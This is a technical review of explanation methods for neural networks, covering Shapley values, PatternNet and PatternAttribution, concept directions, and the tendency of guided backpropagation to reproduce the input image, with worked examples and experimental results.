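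Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then set the top features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, as expected, because marginal values measure how the model's output responds to changes in its inputs, and so does this test. The test concerns only the bank's model, so an applicant who changes a suppressor may get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it.

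**Learning about the data.** The weights could dangerously mislead a surgeon who must decide which tissue to spare, and Haufe and colleagues proposed patterns with this case in mind. Martin and Haufe give a simpler example, in which a model predicts diabetes from a patient's blood glucose and the carbohydrates in a breakfast the patient should have skipped. In their simulation, breakfast raises glucose but has no effect on diabetes. A glucose reading of 140 therefore implies a 94% chance of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate but less than 1% after 110 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for the reading. The model is right to use breakfast, and its Shapley values correctly show that more carbohydrate lowers the prediction. But someone who read those values as facts about health could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe remove this effect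 with a modified Shapley value, but computing it requires knowing which variables cause which.

Inputs that a model ignores can also matter, for example to a biologist choosing genes for the next experiment. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and give the rest a weight of zero. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than using marginal values, because the conditional values also credited correlated genes that the model had dropped.

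The association requirement fits this purpose best, but it can exclude gene interactions that biologists hope to find. The 2026 paper by Haufe and colleagues lists discovering diseases caused by complex interactions of several genes among the aims of explainable AI. If such an interaction had the form of the two coin flips, none of the genes involved would be associated with the disease on its own, and a method that met the requirement would have to score them all at zero.

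## Signal patterns estimated from data in an image classifier

In a one-layer model, multiplying each weight by its pattern entry gave the suppressor a score of zero. Kindermans and colleagues extended the method to VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers. Each neuron is a linear model before its ReLU, so it can have its own pattern. They estimated these patterns from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

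Estimating signal patterns from data makes sense only if a trained network's neurons cancel distractors. Otherwise, their weights may already point along the signal.

### A measure of what an estimate leaves out

A signal estimator $S$ maps a neuron's input $x$ to an estimate, $S(x)$, of the signal in it. The remainder, $x - S(x)$, is the estimated distractor. The signal should account for the neuron's whole output before the ReLU, $y = w \cdot x$, so a sensible estimator satisfies $w \cdot S(x) = y$.

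This condition rules out very little. Take any vector $u$ that is not perpendicular to the weights, and the estimator $S(x) = u\,y/(w \cdot u)$ satisfies it. Kindermans and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that the remainder should not help anyone predict the output. They measure this with

$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v \, \mathrm{corr}\big(w \cdot x,\; v \cdot (x - S(x))\big).$$

The vector $v$ holds the weights of the best linear prediction of the output from the remainder. The value of ρ is 1 if the remainder is uncorrelated with the output and 0 if this prediction is perfect.

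In the two-input example, suppose the noise has the same variance as $y$. Using the weights $(1, -1)$ as the signal direction gives the estimate $(y/2, -y/2)$ and leaves $\varepsilon + y/2$ in both entries of the remainder. This remainder has a correlation of 0.45 with $y$, so ρ is 0.55. Using the pattern $(1, 0)$ leaves only $\varepsilon$ in both entries, so ρ is 1.

### Four estimators

The *identity estimator*, $S(x) = x$, treats the whole input as signal and leads to the z-rule. The *weight-based estimator*, $S(x) = w\,y/(w \cdot w)$, assumes the signal lies along the weight vector and leads to the w²-rule. Kindermans and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation makes the same assumption.

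The other two estimators come from the data. To get ρ = 1, the covariance of the remainder with the output has to be zero, which means that

$$\mathrm{cov}(x, y) = \mathrm{cov}(S(x), y).$$

The *linear pattern* assumes that the signal is a fixed vector times the output, $S(x) = a\,y$. The right-hand side is then $a\,\mathrm{var}(y)$, so $a = \mathrm{cov}(x, y)/\mathrm{var}(y)$. Haufe's group had already derived this pattern for brain data.

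The *two-part pattern* takes the ReLU into account. A negative sum becomes zero whatever its size, so the weights need to cancel distractors only for inputs that activate the neuron, and those inputs may have different distractors from the rest. The estimator therefore has one pattern, $a_+$, for active inputs and another, $a_-$, for inactive ones. Write $E_+$ for an average over active inputs and $E$ for an average over all inputs. Then

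$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w \cdot \big(E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]\big)},$$

and the formula for $a_-$ is the same with averages over inactive inputs.

Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance condition has more than one solution, and in the two-input example the solutions can differ widely. Let $y$ be uniform between −1 and 1. If the noise averages zero, both data-based estimators return $(1, 0)$. If it averages 1, the linear pattern is still $(1, 0)$, but $a_+$ becomes $(2.5, 1.5)$ and $a_-$ becomes $(-0.5, -1.5)$. With these two patterns, the remainder is $\varepsilon - 1.5|y|$ in both entries. It has no linear correlation with $y$, so ρ is 1 for both estimators, even though the one that uses $a_+$ and $a_-$ assigns substantial signal to an input that contains only noise.

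The problem arises because the formula combines an average over all inputs, $E[y]$, with averages over active ones, which mixes some of the average active input into the pattern. Most layers of VGG-16 receive the outputs of ReLUs, which are never negative, so the average inputs to these layers are rarely zero. Sixt and colleagues write the formula with $E_+[y]$ in place of $E[y]$, which returns $(1, 0)$ here whatever the average of the noise.

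### An estimator that keeps the noise

Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, trained a network to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used signal patterns to explain its decisions. Word pairs with a clear sentiment received high scores and stop words received low ones. The researchers judged these explanations meaningful by reading examples.

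They also pointed out that ρ checks whether the estimated distractor contains signal, but not whether the estimated signal contains distractor. Their example is the estimator $S(x) = s + m\,d$, where $s$ is the true signal, $d$ is the true distractor and $m$ is any number. At $m = 100$ the estimated signal is almost entirely distractor. The remainder, $(1 - m)\,d$, contains no signal, so ρ is 1.

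Harbecke and colleagues propose a revised measure and leave its testing to others:

$$\rho'(S) = \max_{v_1} \mathrm{corr}\big(w \cdot x,\; v_1 \cdot S(x)\big) - \max_{v_2} \mathrm{corr}\big(w \cdot x,\; v_2 \cdot (x - S(x))\big).$$

The revision does not solve the problem. The maximum in the first term allows $v_1 = w$, and the weights cancel the distractor in $s + m\,d$ just as they cancel it in the input. The first term is therefore 1, and ρ′ is also 1 for the bad estimator. ρ′ equals ρ for every estimator that satisfies $w \cdot S(x) = y$.

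A better fix would measure how much of the estimated signal cannot be predicted from the output. The weight-based estimator and the linear pattern would pass this test automatically, because their estimates are a fixed vector times $y$ and contain no independent noise. The objection matters most for the identity estimator, which is the case $m = 1$. It leaves no remainder for ρ to measure, and Kindermans and colleagues left it out of their comparison of ρ scores.

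### Two backward passes

With the patterns in hand, Kindermans and colleagues define two methods, and both reuse the backward pass of the gradient. Write $p_{ij}$ for entry $i$ of the active pattern of unit $j$. When unit $j$ is active, the factors are

$$C_{ij} = p_{ij} \;\;\text{(PatternNet)}, \qquad C_{ij} = w_{ij}\,p_{ij} \;\;\text{(PatternAttribution)}.$$

Inactive units pass nothing to the layer below. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) implements PatternNet with a small code change, replacing the weights in a gradient pass with patterns, and obtains PatternAttribution from PatternNet by changing the parameters.

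PatternNet estimates the signal, so it produces an image in the colours of the input. PatternAttribution estimates how much each part of the signal contributes to the output, so it produces a heat map. Its root point for unit $j$ is the estimated distractor, $x - p_j\,y$, where $p_j$ is the unit's whole pattern. The method therefore learns the root point from data. As in the linear model, the products $w_{ij}\,p_{ij}$ sum to 1 for each unit, which conserves relevance.

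### The experiments on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues fitted the patterns on half of the ImageNet training set, which took three to four hours on four GPUs. They fitted the prediction vectors $v$ on the other half and computed ρ on the 50,000 validation images, which neither step had used.

They then tested whole heat maps with a form of the deletion test. They divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the patches by total score, and replaced the top 100, about a sixth of the image, one by one with their average colour. A better heat map should make the probability of the originally predicted class fall faster.

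| Estimator | Heat map | Result on ρ | Rank in patch removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-part pattern | PatternAttribution | high throughout, best in dense layers | 1 |
| Identity | z-rule | not measured | 2 |
| Weight-based | w²-rule | some success in the first layer, little better than random in higher layers | 3 |
| Linear pattern | weight × linear pattern | level with the two-part pattern in all but one convolutional layer, lower in dense layers | 4 |
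| Random | random order | near zero | 5 |

The weights do not do much better than random directions, which is striking because random directions are a weak baseline. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the weights, so dividing by $w \cdot u$ makes the estimate enormous and leaves a remainder that is little more than a copy of the output.

The linear pattern's results are harder to explain. It scored better than the weights on ρ but worse than both the weights and the identity estimator when patches were removed.

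A high ρ is weak evidence for either pattern. Both formulas come from setting the covariance in ρ to zero, so both patterns score 1 by construction on the data used to fit them. A high score on the validation images mainly shows that the patterns carry over to new photographs. The correlation that the linear pattern leaves in the dense layers presumably comes from the ReLU or from fitting errors.

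The two tests also address different senses of use, since ρ concerns informational use, one neuron at a time, and patch removal concerns functional use by the whole network. The z-rule keeps every distractor and still came second in patch removal, which isn't surprising because maps score higher on that test when they mark suppressors.

This does not explain why the two patterns performed so differently in the removal test when ρ was about equal for them in most layers. The dense layers may be responsible, because they come first in the backward pass and errors there carry into every layer below. The average input that the two-part formula mixes in could also matter. Testing two-part patterns in the dense layers with linear patterns elsewhere would help decide between these explanations. PatternAttribution's better result does not show that a higher ρ produces a better heat map.

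### From poor signal estimates to unused features

Kindermans and colleagues conclude from the low ρ scores that the "weights do not correspond to the detected stimulus" in a neural network, and that VGG-16 deals largely with structured distractors. The scores don't imply that maps built from weights highlight features the network doesn't use, as the example of a neuron with two identical inputs shows.

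Suppose a neuron's two inputs are always equal, $x_1 = x_2$, and its weights are $(1, 0)$, so its output $y$ depends only on $x_1$. The weight-based estimate is $(y, 0)$, which leaves a remainder of $(0, y)$. The remainder's second entry predicts the output perfectly, so ρ is 0, the worst possible score, even though the weights mark exactly the input that determines the output. The linear pattern, $(1, 1)$, has a perfect ρ but also marks $x_2$, which the neuron does not use.

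So ρ can be low for the weights because the neuron cancels a distractor, or because other inputs carry the same information as the ones the neuron uses. Such redundancy is common in photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and in the layers computed from them. This weakens the evidence that VGG-16 mostly cancels distractors, although the network may still do so.

If "use" means functional use, the inference fails even when there is a distractor, because the weights still determine how the neuron's output responds to each input. Kindermans and colleagues do not dispute this, and say that pictures of a network's function complement those of the signal. Their results are evidence against the narrower claim that a map made from weights shows what the network detected in the image. This criticism applies to guided backpropagation because its users take its output as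 a picture of the detected signal.

### What the patterns assume

The method treats every neuron separately and then chains the results, which can go wrong even without ReLUs. Suppose a network computes $x_1 - x_2$ in two steps:

- $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$
- $h_2 = x_2$
- output $= h_1 - 2h_2$

With the data from the two-input example, $h_1$ equals $y + 2\varepsilon$ and $h_2$ equals $\varepsilon$. The pattern of the output unit is $(1, 0)$, so all the relevance goes to $h_1$. Both weights of $h_1$ are 1, and if $y$ and $\varepsilon$ have equal variance, its pattern is $(0.6, 0.4)$. PatternAttribution therefore assigns 60% of the output to $x_1$ and 40% to $x_2$, which is pure noise, and PatternNet gives the same split.

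For a single layer that computes the same function, the method gives the correct answer, $(1, 0)$. It fails on the two-layer version because the noise in $h_1$ is part of that unit's output until the next layer cancels it, so the unit's pattern includes the noise as signal. The guarantee for linear models thus applies to each layer separately, but a deep network may cancel a distractor many layers after it enters.

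The second assumption is that covariance captures the relation between a neuron's inputs and its output. Sixt and colleagues show what this does to the patterns by rewriting the formula as

$$a = \frac{\Sigma\,w}{w \cdot \Sigma\,w},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the neuron's inputs. For the two-part pattern, they compute it over active inputs only. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ stretches a vector along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Repeating this multiplication is a standard way to find the single direction of greatest variation, and each pattern has undergone one round of it. The patterns of different neurons in a layer therefore tend to resemble one another.

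Sixt and colleagues checked this in VGG-16 by collecting each layer's patterns in a matrix and comparing its two largest singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. In almost every layer, the first was more than six times the second. A PatternNet image may therefore depend more on whatever varies most in photographs than on the neuron it is meant to explain. PatternAttribution multiplies the patterns by the weights, which makes a similar proof difficult, but Sixt and colleagues found that its maps, too, barely depend on the network's last layers.

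The third assumption is that one active pattern per neuron is enough for all images. If a neuron fires for both wheels and clock faces, its pattern averages over the two, and PatternAttribution uses that average whether the photograph shows a bicycle or a clock. The image affects the backward pass only through the starting score, the ReLUs that are active and the units that max-pooling keeps. PatternLocal, the 2025 extension to non-linear models, instead estimates a pattern in the neighbourhood of one input.

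### Later tests of PatternAttribution

The original removal test compared estimators with each other and left out several popular methods. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) compared a wider range of methods on VGG-16, using patterns from the original work. They removed image tiles once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. They also used 11,849 images with a box marking the object. For each image, they selected as many top-scored pixels as the box contained and counted how many fell inside it.

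| Method | Removal, 8 × 8 tiles | Removal, 14 × 14 tiles | Share of pixels in box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.396 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.399 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.404 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| z⁺-rule | 0.471 | 0.486 | 0.397 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.593 |

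SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Schulz and colleagues' information bottleneck adds noise inside the network to find regions that aren't needed for the prediction. PatternAttribution does far better than chance but has no particular advantage over the other methods. Guided backpropagation does slightly better on removal, even though it relies on the weights that scored poorly on ρ.

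Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, found much the same when they removed up to 100 patches from each of the 50,000 validation images. PatternAttribution beat gradient × input, as in the original experiment, but performed only about as well as guided backpropagation and several methods that average gradients.

They also found that it inherits the saturation problem. On the two-input data with output $1 - \max(0, 1 - z)$, where $z = x_1 - x_2$, it assigns zero to both inputs whenever $z$ is above 1. As a remedy, they average its backward pass over points on a line from a baseline to the input, then multiply by the distance from the baseline. This hybrid had the best result in their removal test.

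The hybrid gives $x_2$ a score of zero, but the multiplication brings noise back into the scores. In a linear model, the hybrid equals the pattern times integrated gradients. With a baseline of zero, the scores for the original two-input model are therefore $(3, 0)$ at $(3, 2)$ and $(-1, 0)$ at $(-1, -2)$, although the output is 1 both times.

Researchers have also applied patterns to brain recordings, the field where the idea originated. In *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the scalp recordings of 88 people to identify the emotion in the face each person was viewing. They then removed the features that each attribution method scored highly and retrained the networks without them. No method consistently performed best, and they recommended a variant of SmoothGrad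 because it was the easiest to implement.

### Patterns for concepts inside a network

The idea has had more success with directions inside a network than with pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the concept activation vector, a direction in a layer's activations that represents a human concept such as stripes. The vector comes from the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. Its dot product with the gradient of a class score is supposed to measure how the score responds to more stripes.

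The classifier's weights are a filter, so distractors can shift their direction away from the concept's. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) replaced the weights with a pattern computed from the covariance between the activations and the concept label. For a yes-or-no label, this reduces to the average activation for images with the concept minus the average for images without it.

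The simplest test again uses a model with weights $(1, -1)$. The concept lies along $(1, 1)$, so adding it has no effect on the output, and the pattern correctly gives a sensitivity of zero. The weights of the classifier, a second model trained to detect the concept, give a sensitivity that changes with the direction of the distractor, which is unrelated noise. Here the weights do mislead about functional use, because they do not describe how the first model responds to the concept.

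Pahde and colleagues then inserted known concepts into real images, such as a timestamp on some photographs of skin lesions. The resulting change in activations gives the concept's true direction. Across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and three datasets, the pattern was closer to this direction than the classifier's weights were. The weights, which act as a filter, were better at detecting whether an image contained the concept.

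A better direction also helped to remove shortcuts. Pahde and colleagues put the timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images so that networks could learn it as a clue, then retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp direction. For a ResNet-18 network, accuracy with a timestamp on every test image rose from 0.54 to 0.73 with the pattern, and to at most 0.60 with any classifier's weights. But accuracy on clean images fell from 0.84 to 0.76 with the pattern and hardly changed with the classifiers' weights, so the pattern correction also removed something useful. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also describes the pattern version as more robust when activations are noisy.

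Estimated patterns are less accurate when concepts are correlated. If an image patch can show a car or a tree but not both, a strong "car" signal coincides with a weak "tree" signal, so the pattern for "car" includes a negative multiple of the tree direction. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, built artificial data with three mutually exclusive concepts and known directions. The covariance formula recovered the directions less reliably on this data, even when given the true strength of each concept.

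Computing the covariance only over patches that contain the concept, so that only its strength varies, restored a perfect match. This repair resembles the two-part pattern, which also separates the cases where a neuron is active from the rest. The repair works if the strength of a concept, when present, is independent of the other concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues built that independence into their artificial data, but it may not hold in photographs, where a larger car can hide more of the tree behind it.

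## Guided backpropagation and the recovery of the input image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) concluded in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, regardless of the network's output. They applied it to a photograph of a cat and an untrained network with random weights, and the map showed the cat. This result contradicts a common explanation of such heat maps, which approximates the network by a linear function, so that the map shows the learned weights. Under that explanation, random weights should have produced a map of random noise.

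### Three treatments of the ReLU

Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient and from an older method, DeconvNet, in what it does at each ReLU. Let $z_j$ be the sum that unit $j$ computed in the forward pass, and let $r_j$ be the score that reaches it from above. The score that continues downward is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:}\quad & r_j \ \text{ if } z_j > 0\\
\text{DeconvNet:}\quad & r_j \ \text{ if } r_j > 0\\
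\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & r_j \ \text{ if } z_j > 0 \text{ and } r_j > 0
\end{aligned}$$

and zero otherwise.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the plain gradient as a heat map for image classifiers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used DeconvNet to show what in an image excites a chosen unit. Zeiler and Fergus set every other activation in the unit's layer to zero and propagated the remaining one back to the pixels. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so they reasoned that the reconstructed ones shouldn't be either, and they applied a ReLU on the backward pass too. At max-pooling layers, DeconvNet returns each value to the position that held the maximum, which the forward pass records as a "switch".

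In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network without max-pooling, so DeconvNet had no switches to use and its pictures of the higher layers lost their structure. They combined the gradient's mask with DeconvNet's, which gave sharp pictures. They explained that they dropped negative scores because these belong to units that lower the activation under study.

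The small network from the first section shows the drawback of this. Its output is $h_1 - h_2$, so the scores at the hidden units are 1 and −1. Both units are active at the input $(1, 2)$. At $(1, -2)$, the ReLU sets $h_1$ to 0, $h_2$ is 3, and the output is −3.

| Method | Scores at (1, 2) | Scores at (1, −2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (−1, 1.5) | (−2, 0.5) |
| DeconvNet | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
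| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

At $(1, 2)$, guided backpropagation discards the path through $h_2$ and gives $x_1$ a positive score, although raising $x_1$ lowers the output. At $(1, -2)$, its map is blank because the only active unit has a negative output weight. DeconvNet still returns $(1, 1)$ there because it passes the signal back through an inactive unit.

The map at $(1, 2)$ also hardly depends on the class. Any class that adds $h_1$ and subtracts $h_2$, in whatever amounts, gets a multiple of $(1, 1)$. A class that did the opposite would get a multiple of $(2, -0.5)$, so the class still matters a little with only two hidden units, but it hardly matters with hundreds.

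### Why an untrained network returns the image

Nie and colleagues start with a network consisting of a convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. Every weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Each filter in the convolutional layer processes one small patch of the image at a time.

A patch with two pixels can be pictured as an arrow. Suppose it points 20 degrees above the horizontal, and eight filters of equal length point in directions 45 degrees apart, starting from zero. A filter is active if it lies within 90 degrees of the patch, so the four at −45, 0, 45 and 90 degrees are active. Suppose class A gives these four the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, and class B gives them the opposite weights.

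| Method | Direction of the map for class A | Direction for class B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | −67.5° | 112.5° |
| Guided backpropagation | 0° | 45° |

The two gradient maps point in opposite directions, and neither is close to the patch's direction. Both guided maps are within 25 degrees of it. Each guided map is a sum of only the active filters, with positive weights, and every active filter is within 90 degrees of the patch.

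The general argument replaces the eight filters with a large number $N$. Write $y$ for the patch, $w_i$ for filter $i$, and $v_i$ for the weight that connects the filter's response at this patch to the chosen class. Guided backpropagation sends the patch

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0, v_i)\; w_i\; \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0],$$

where the last factor is 1 for active filters and 0 for the rest. With many filters, the sum is close to $N$ times the average term. Since $v_i$ and $w_i$ are independent, the average of the product is the product of two averages:

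- The average of $\max(0, v_i)$ is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights.
- The average of $w_i$, counting inactive filters as zero, is $(c/\sqrt{2\pi})\, y / \lVert y \rVert$. For every active filter that leans to one side of the patch, an equally likely one leans to the other, so only the part along the patch survives.

Guided backpropagation therefore returns a copy of the patch. The class affects the result only through $v_i$, and the average positive weight is the same for every class.

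Guided backpropagation needs both masks to recover the input image. The gradient uses $v_i$ itself, which averages to zero, and DeconvNet includes inactive filters, which makes the average filter zero, so both methods give noise in this network.

The last step returns every patch at the same length, however faint it was, so the patches form the original image only if they all had about the same length to begin with. Nie and colleagues assume this. Without that assumption, the result would be a version of the image with its contrast evened out, which would still not be an explanation of a class.

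### Small filters, pooling and depth

The sideways parts of the filters cancel only on average, and a filter with more weights has more sideways directions to cancel. The number of filters needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights in each filter. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, which have 27 weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected unit that takes a whole 224 × 224 colour image as input has 150,528 weights, over 5,000 times as many.

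Their experiments fit this. The untrained network on which guided backpropagation drew the cat had 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, and the gradient and DeconvNet produced noise on it. On a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. They then shrank the image to 64 × 64 pixels and raised the number of hidden units to 70,000, but guided backpropagation still drew a worse picture than on a convolutional network with 64 filters.

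Adding a max-pooling layer made the cat appear in the DeconvNet map too. The largest activation in each pooled group is nearly always positive, so the pooling switches act much like the missing ReLU mask. The match is imperfect because a group may contain no active units, or several, of which pooling keeps only one. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch causes the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

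On an untrained VGG-16, which has max-pooling and many more layers, both methods reproduced the cat in fine detail. The proof for deep networks is weaker than the experiment because it assumes that the scores arriving at the first layer are independent random numbers with mean zero. The one-layer result suggests that each guided step instead pulls the scores towards the activations of the layer below. This dependence should help recover the image, and in the 2025 account it is the main mechanism.

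### What training changes

The weight vectors of trained filters cover only some directions. First-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so a smooth patch of sky activates few of them and fades from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more of the image. On a trained VGG-16, guided backpropagation produces a map that looks much like the output of a simple edge detector, with some of the background missing.

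To find out which layers do this filtering, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a given layer and left the later layers random. The more convolutional layers they loaded, the more background disappeared. Once they had loaded the weights up to the fifth and last convolutional block, loading the rest made almost no difference. They also randomised single layers of the trained network. A random first layer blurred the map, a random layer in the third block left much of the background in, and a random layer in the fifth block had little effect. Guided backpropagation does badly on the randomization test because the fully connected layers, which turn the detected features into a decision, hardly affect the map.

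Nie and colleagues explain why the trained network's map changes little with the chosen class by comparing the weights into two units of its first fully connected layer. Because the histograms of these weights look alike, they infer that the two units would give nearly the same map. That doesn't follow, since shuffling a unit's weights can completely change what it responds to without changing the histogram. Their direct measurements are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they chose two classes at random and measured the distance between the two maps. On average, the distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both the trained and the untrained VGG-16.

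They also altered a photograph of a panda so that the trained network classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat), though the change was too small for a person to notice. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided map barely changed. This is weaker evidence than the distances because it comes from a single image, and a network could in principle use the same black-and-white fur to identify either class.

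Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, had already found that the starting point of the backward pass matters little. They kept the ReLU masks and pooling switches from one forward pass and started the backward pass from the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, or a random positive mixture of all units. The maps barely differed, especially for deep layers. Zeiler and Fergus had used DeconvNet on images that strongly excite a unit and read the maps as showing what that unit responds to. The finding undercuts this reading, because most of the information already comes from the choice of image.

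Mahendran and Vedaldi reported the same insensitivity for the plain gradient, which seems to contradict the distances that Nie and colleagues measured. Both may be right, because Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the maps by eye, and two gradient maps can highlight the same region but still differ pixel by pixel.

The maps still carry some information about where objects are. Mahendran and Vedaldi cut out the main object in 4,276 photographs with these maps, using a standard segmentation tool to turn each map into an outline. They scored each outline by its percentage overlap with the true one. On the AlexNet network, maps from a close relative of guided backpropagation scored 56%, the gradient 57% and DeconvNet 48%. A fixed blob in the middle of every image scored 46%. Fewer than half of the object categories were among those the network had learned to name. The guided map therefore tends to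 mark whatever object is in the foreground, and a user cannot tell from it which of two objects led to a given label. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists this lack of class discrimination as the method's main drawback.

### Maps as the information that takes part

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that guided backpropagation maps resemble the input but draw a more favourable conclusion. In their view, a map shows the input information that takes part in a decision rather than a score for each pixel.

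They measure how closely a map matches the input by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For one layer, the dot product of the map with the layer's input equals

$$\sum_{j \text{ active}} z_j r_j.$$

Every active $z_j$ is positive, so a term can be negative only if $r_j$ is negative. Guided backpropagation drops those terms, which raises the sum. In the small network at $(1, 2)$, the sum is $3 - 1 = 2$ for the gradient and 3 for guided backpropagation. The cosine similarity with the input rises from 0.50 to 0.95.

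Zheng and colleagues use the term "negative filtering rule" for any rule that increases the sum by leaving out terms. They show that the z⁺-rule is also a negative filtering rule, as is RectGrad, which keeps only the units with the largest product of activation and score. Sixt and colleagues had attributed the failures of guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule to different causes.

A second theorem extends the argument to many layers. If the scores that reach a layer resemble its activations, the scores passed back to its input resemble that input at least as closely as they would if the incoming scores were random. The proof assumes that the layer's weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Random weights nearly meet this condition, while the trained VGG-16 departs from it, which may partly explain why its maps match the image less closely.

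The account makes several predictions that Zheng and colleagues tested on VGG-16:

- **More filtered layers should give a closer match.** They replaced the gradient's rule with guided backpropagation one layer at a time from the top, and the similarity to the input rose as they went.
- **Random weights need not be Gaussian.** Weights that favour no direction, drawn from a ring, worked as well as Gaussian ones. Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours some directions, worked much worse. Zheng and colleagues count this against the earlier theory, but a proof that assumes Gaussian weights does not imply that other weights fail.
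- **Deleting weights should do more damage than randomising them.** When they set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero, for instance by keeping 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer, the maps lost much of their content. The argument by Nie and colleagues would lead one to expect this as well, since it needs many units to average over.
- **The size of the activations should not matter in high layers.** Starting from only the largest tenth of a high layer's activations, or only the smallest non-zero tenth, gave nearly the same map.

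These results support the mechanism, but Zheng and colleagues base the claim about decisions on another experiment, in which they fed the maps back into the network. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared how much each feature in the last layer contributed to the decision when the input was the photograph and when it was the map alone. The contributions stayed much the same for one group of images and changed a lot for the other. The network was more often right about the first group.

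They repeated this with backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a network to force a chosen label. The guided maps highlighted the triggers of all four attacks. The map alone was enough to reproduce the decision for two of the attacks, but not for the other two, one of which slightly warps the whole image.

Neither experiment distinguishes between the two interpretations. If a guided map is a partial copy of the photograph, a network should often recognise the copy, especially when the photograph is easy to classify. A copy would also include a conspicuous trigger. Useful controls would have been to feed the network the output of an ordinary edge detector and to compute guided maps of images containing the triggers using a network that had no backdoor.

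### Whether the two accounts conflict

Zheng and colleagues agree with Nie and colleagues on the mathematics and present the earlier theorem as a special case of their own. But Nie and colleagues call the recovery of the input image "unrelated to the network decisions", while Zheng and colleagues hold that it reflects the information behind those decisions.

The first statement is too strong for a trained network, because the convolutional layers determine what remains in the map and the decision depends on those layers. The second is too strong because information can reach the upper layers without having any effect there. Suppose two hidden units both copy a positive input $x_3$, and the output adds one and subtracts the other. Changing $x_3$ never changes the output, so its gradient is zero. Guided backpropagation keeps the positive path, drops the negative one and gives $x_3$ a score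 of 1. The input takes part in the calculation, as Zheng and colleagues would say, but the network makes no functional use of it. The network may not make informational use of $x_3$ either, since $x_3$ could be pure noise.

A bright region in a guided map is evidence that something there activated the network's units, but poor evidence that the region raised the score of the class in question. Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude from the randomization results that a map so insensitive to a network's parameters cannot by itself support strong claims about the network's reasoning.

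The alignment account is more convincing as a way to follow what survives from layer to layer. Zheng and colleagues examined a photograph of a loupe (a small magnifying glass) that a network had labelled a bathtub. When they started the backward pass from the activations of successively higher layers, the colours and background faded, and a drain and a human figure came to dominate. They attribute the mistake to the drain. This is plausible, but confirming it would require painting out the drain and checking whether the label changed.

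## Positive relevance rules that lose the final layers

The z⁺-rule can produce heat maps that depend as little on the class as those of guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues applied the rule to VGG-16 with a photograph of a cat and a dog, once for the class "Persian cat" and once for "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both heat maps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference (the sum of its absolute values) was only 0.000371.

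VGG-16 computes its class scores in the last layer, where each class has its own weights. Changing those weights changes the output, so a map of the features the network uses has to reflect them. The z⁺-rule uses them in the first step of the backward pass, but the later steps erase almost all of that information.

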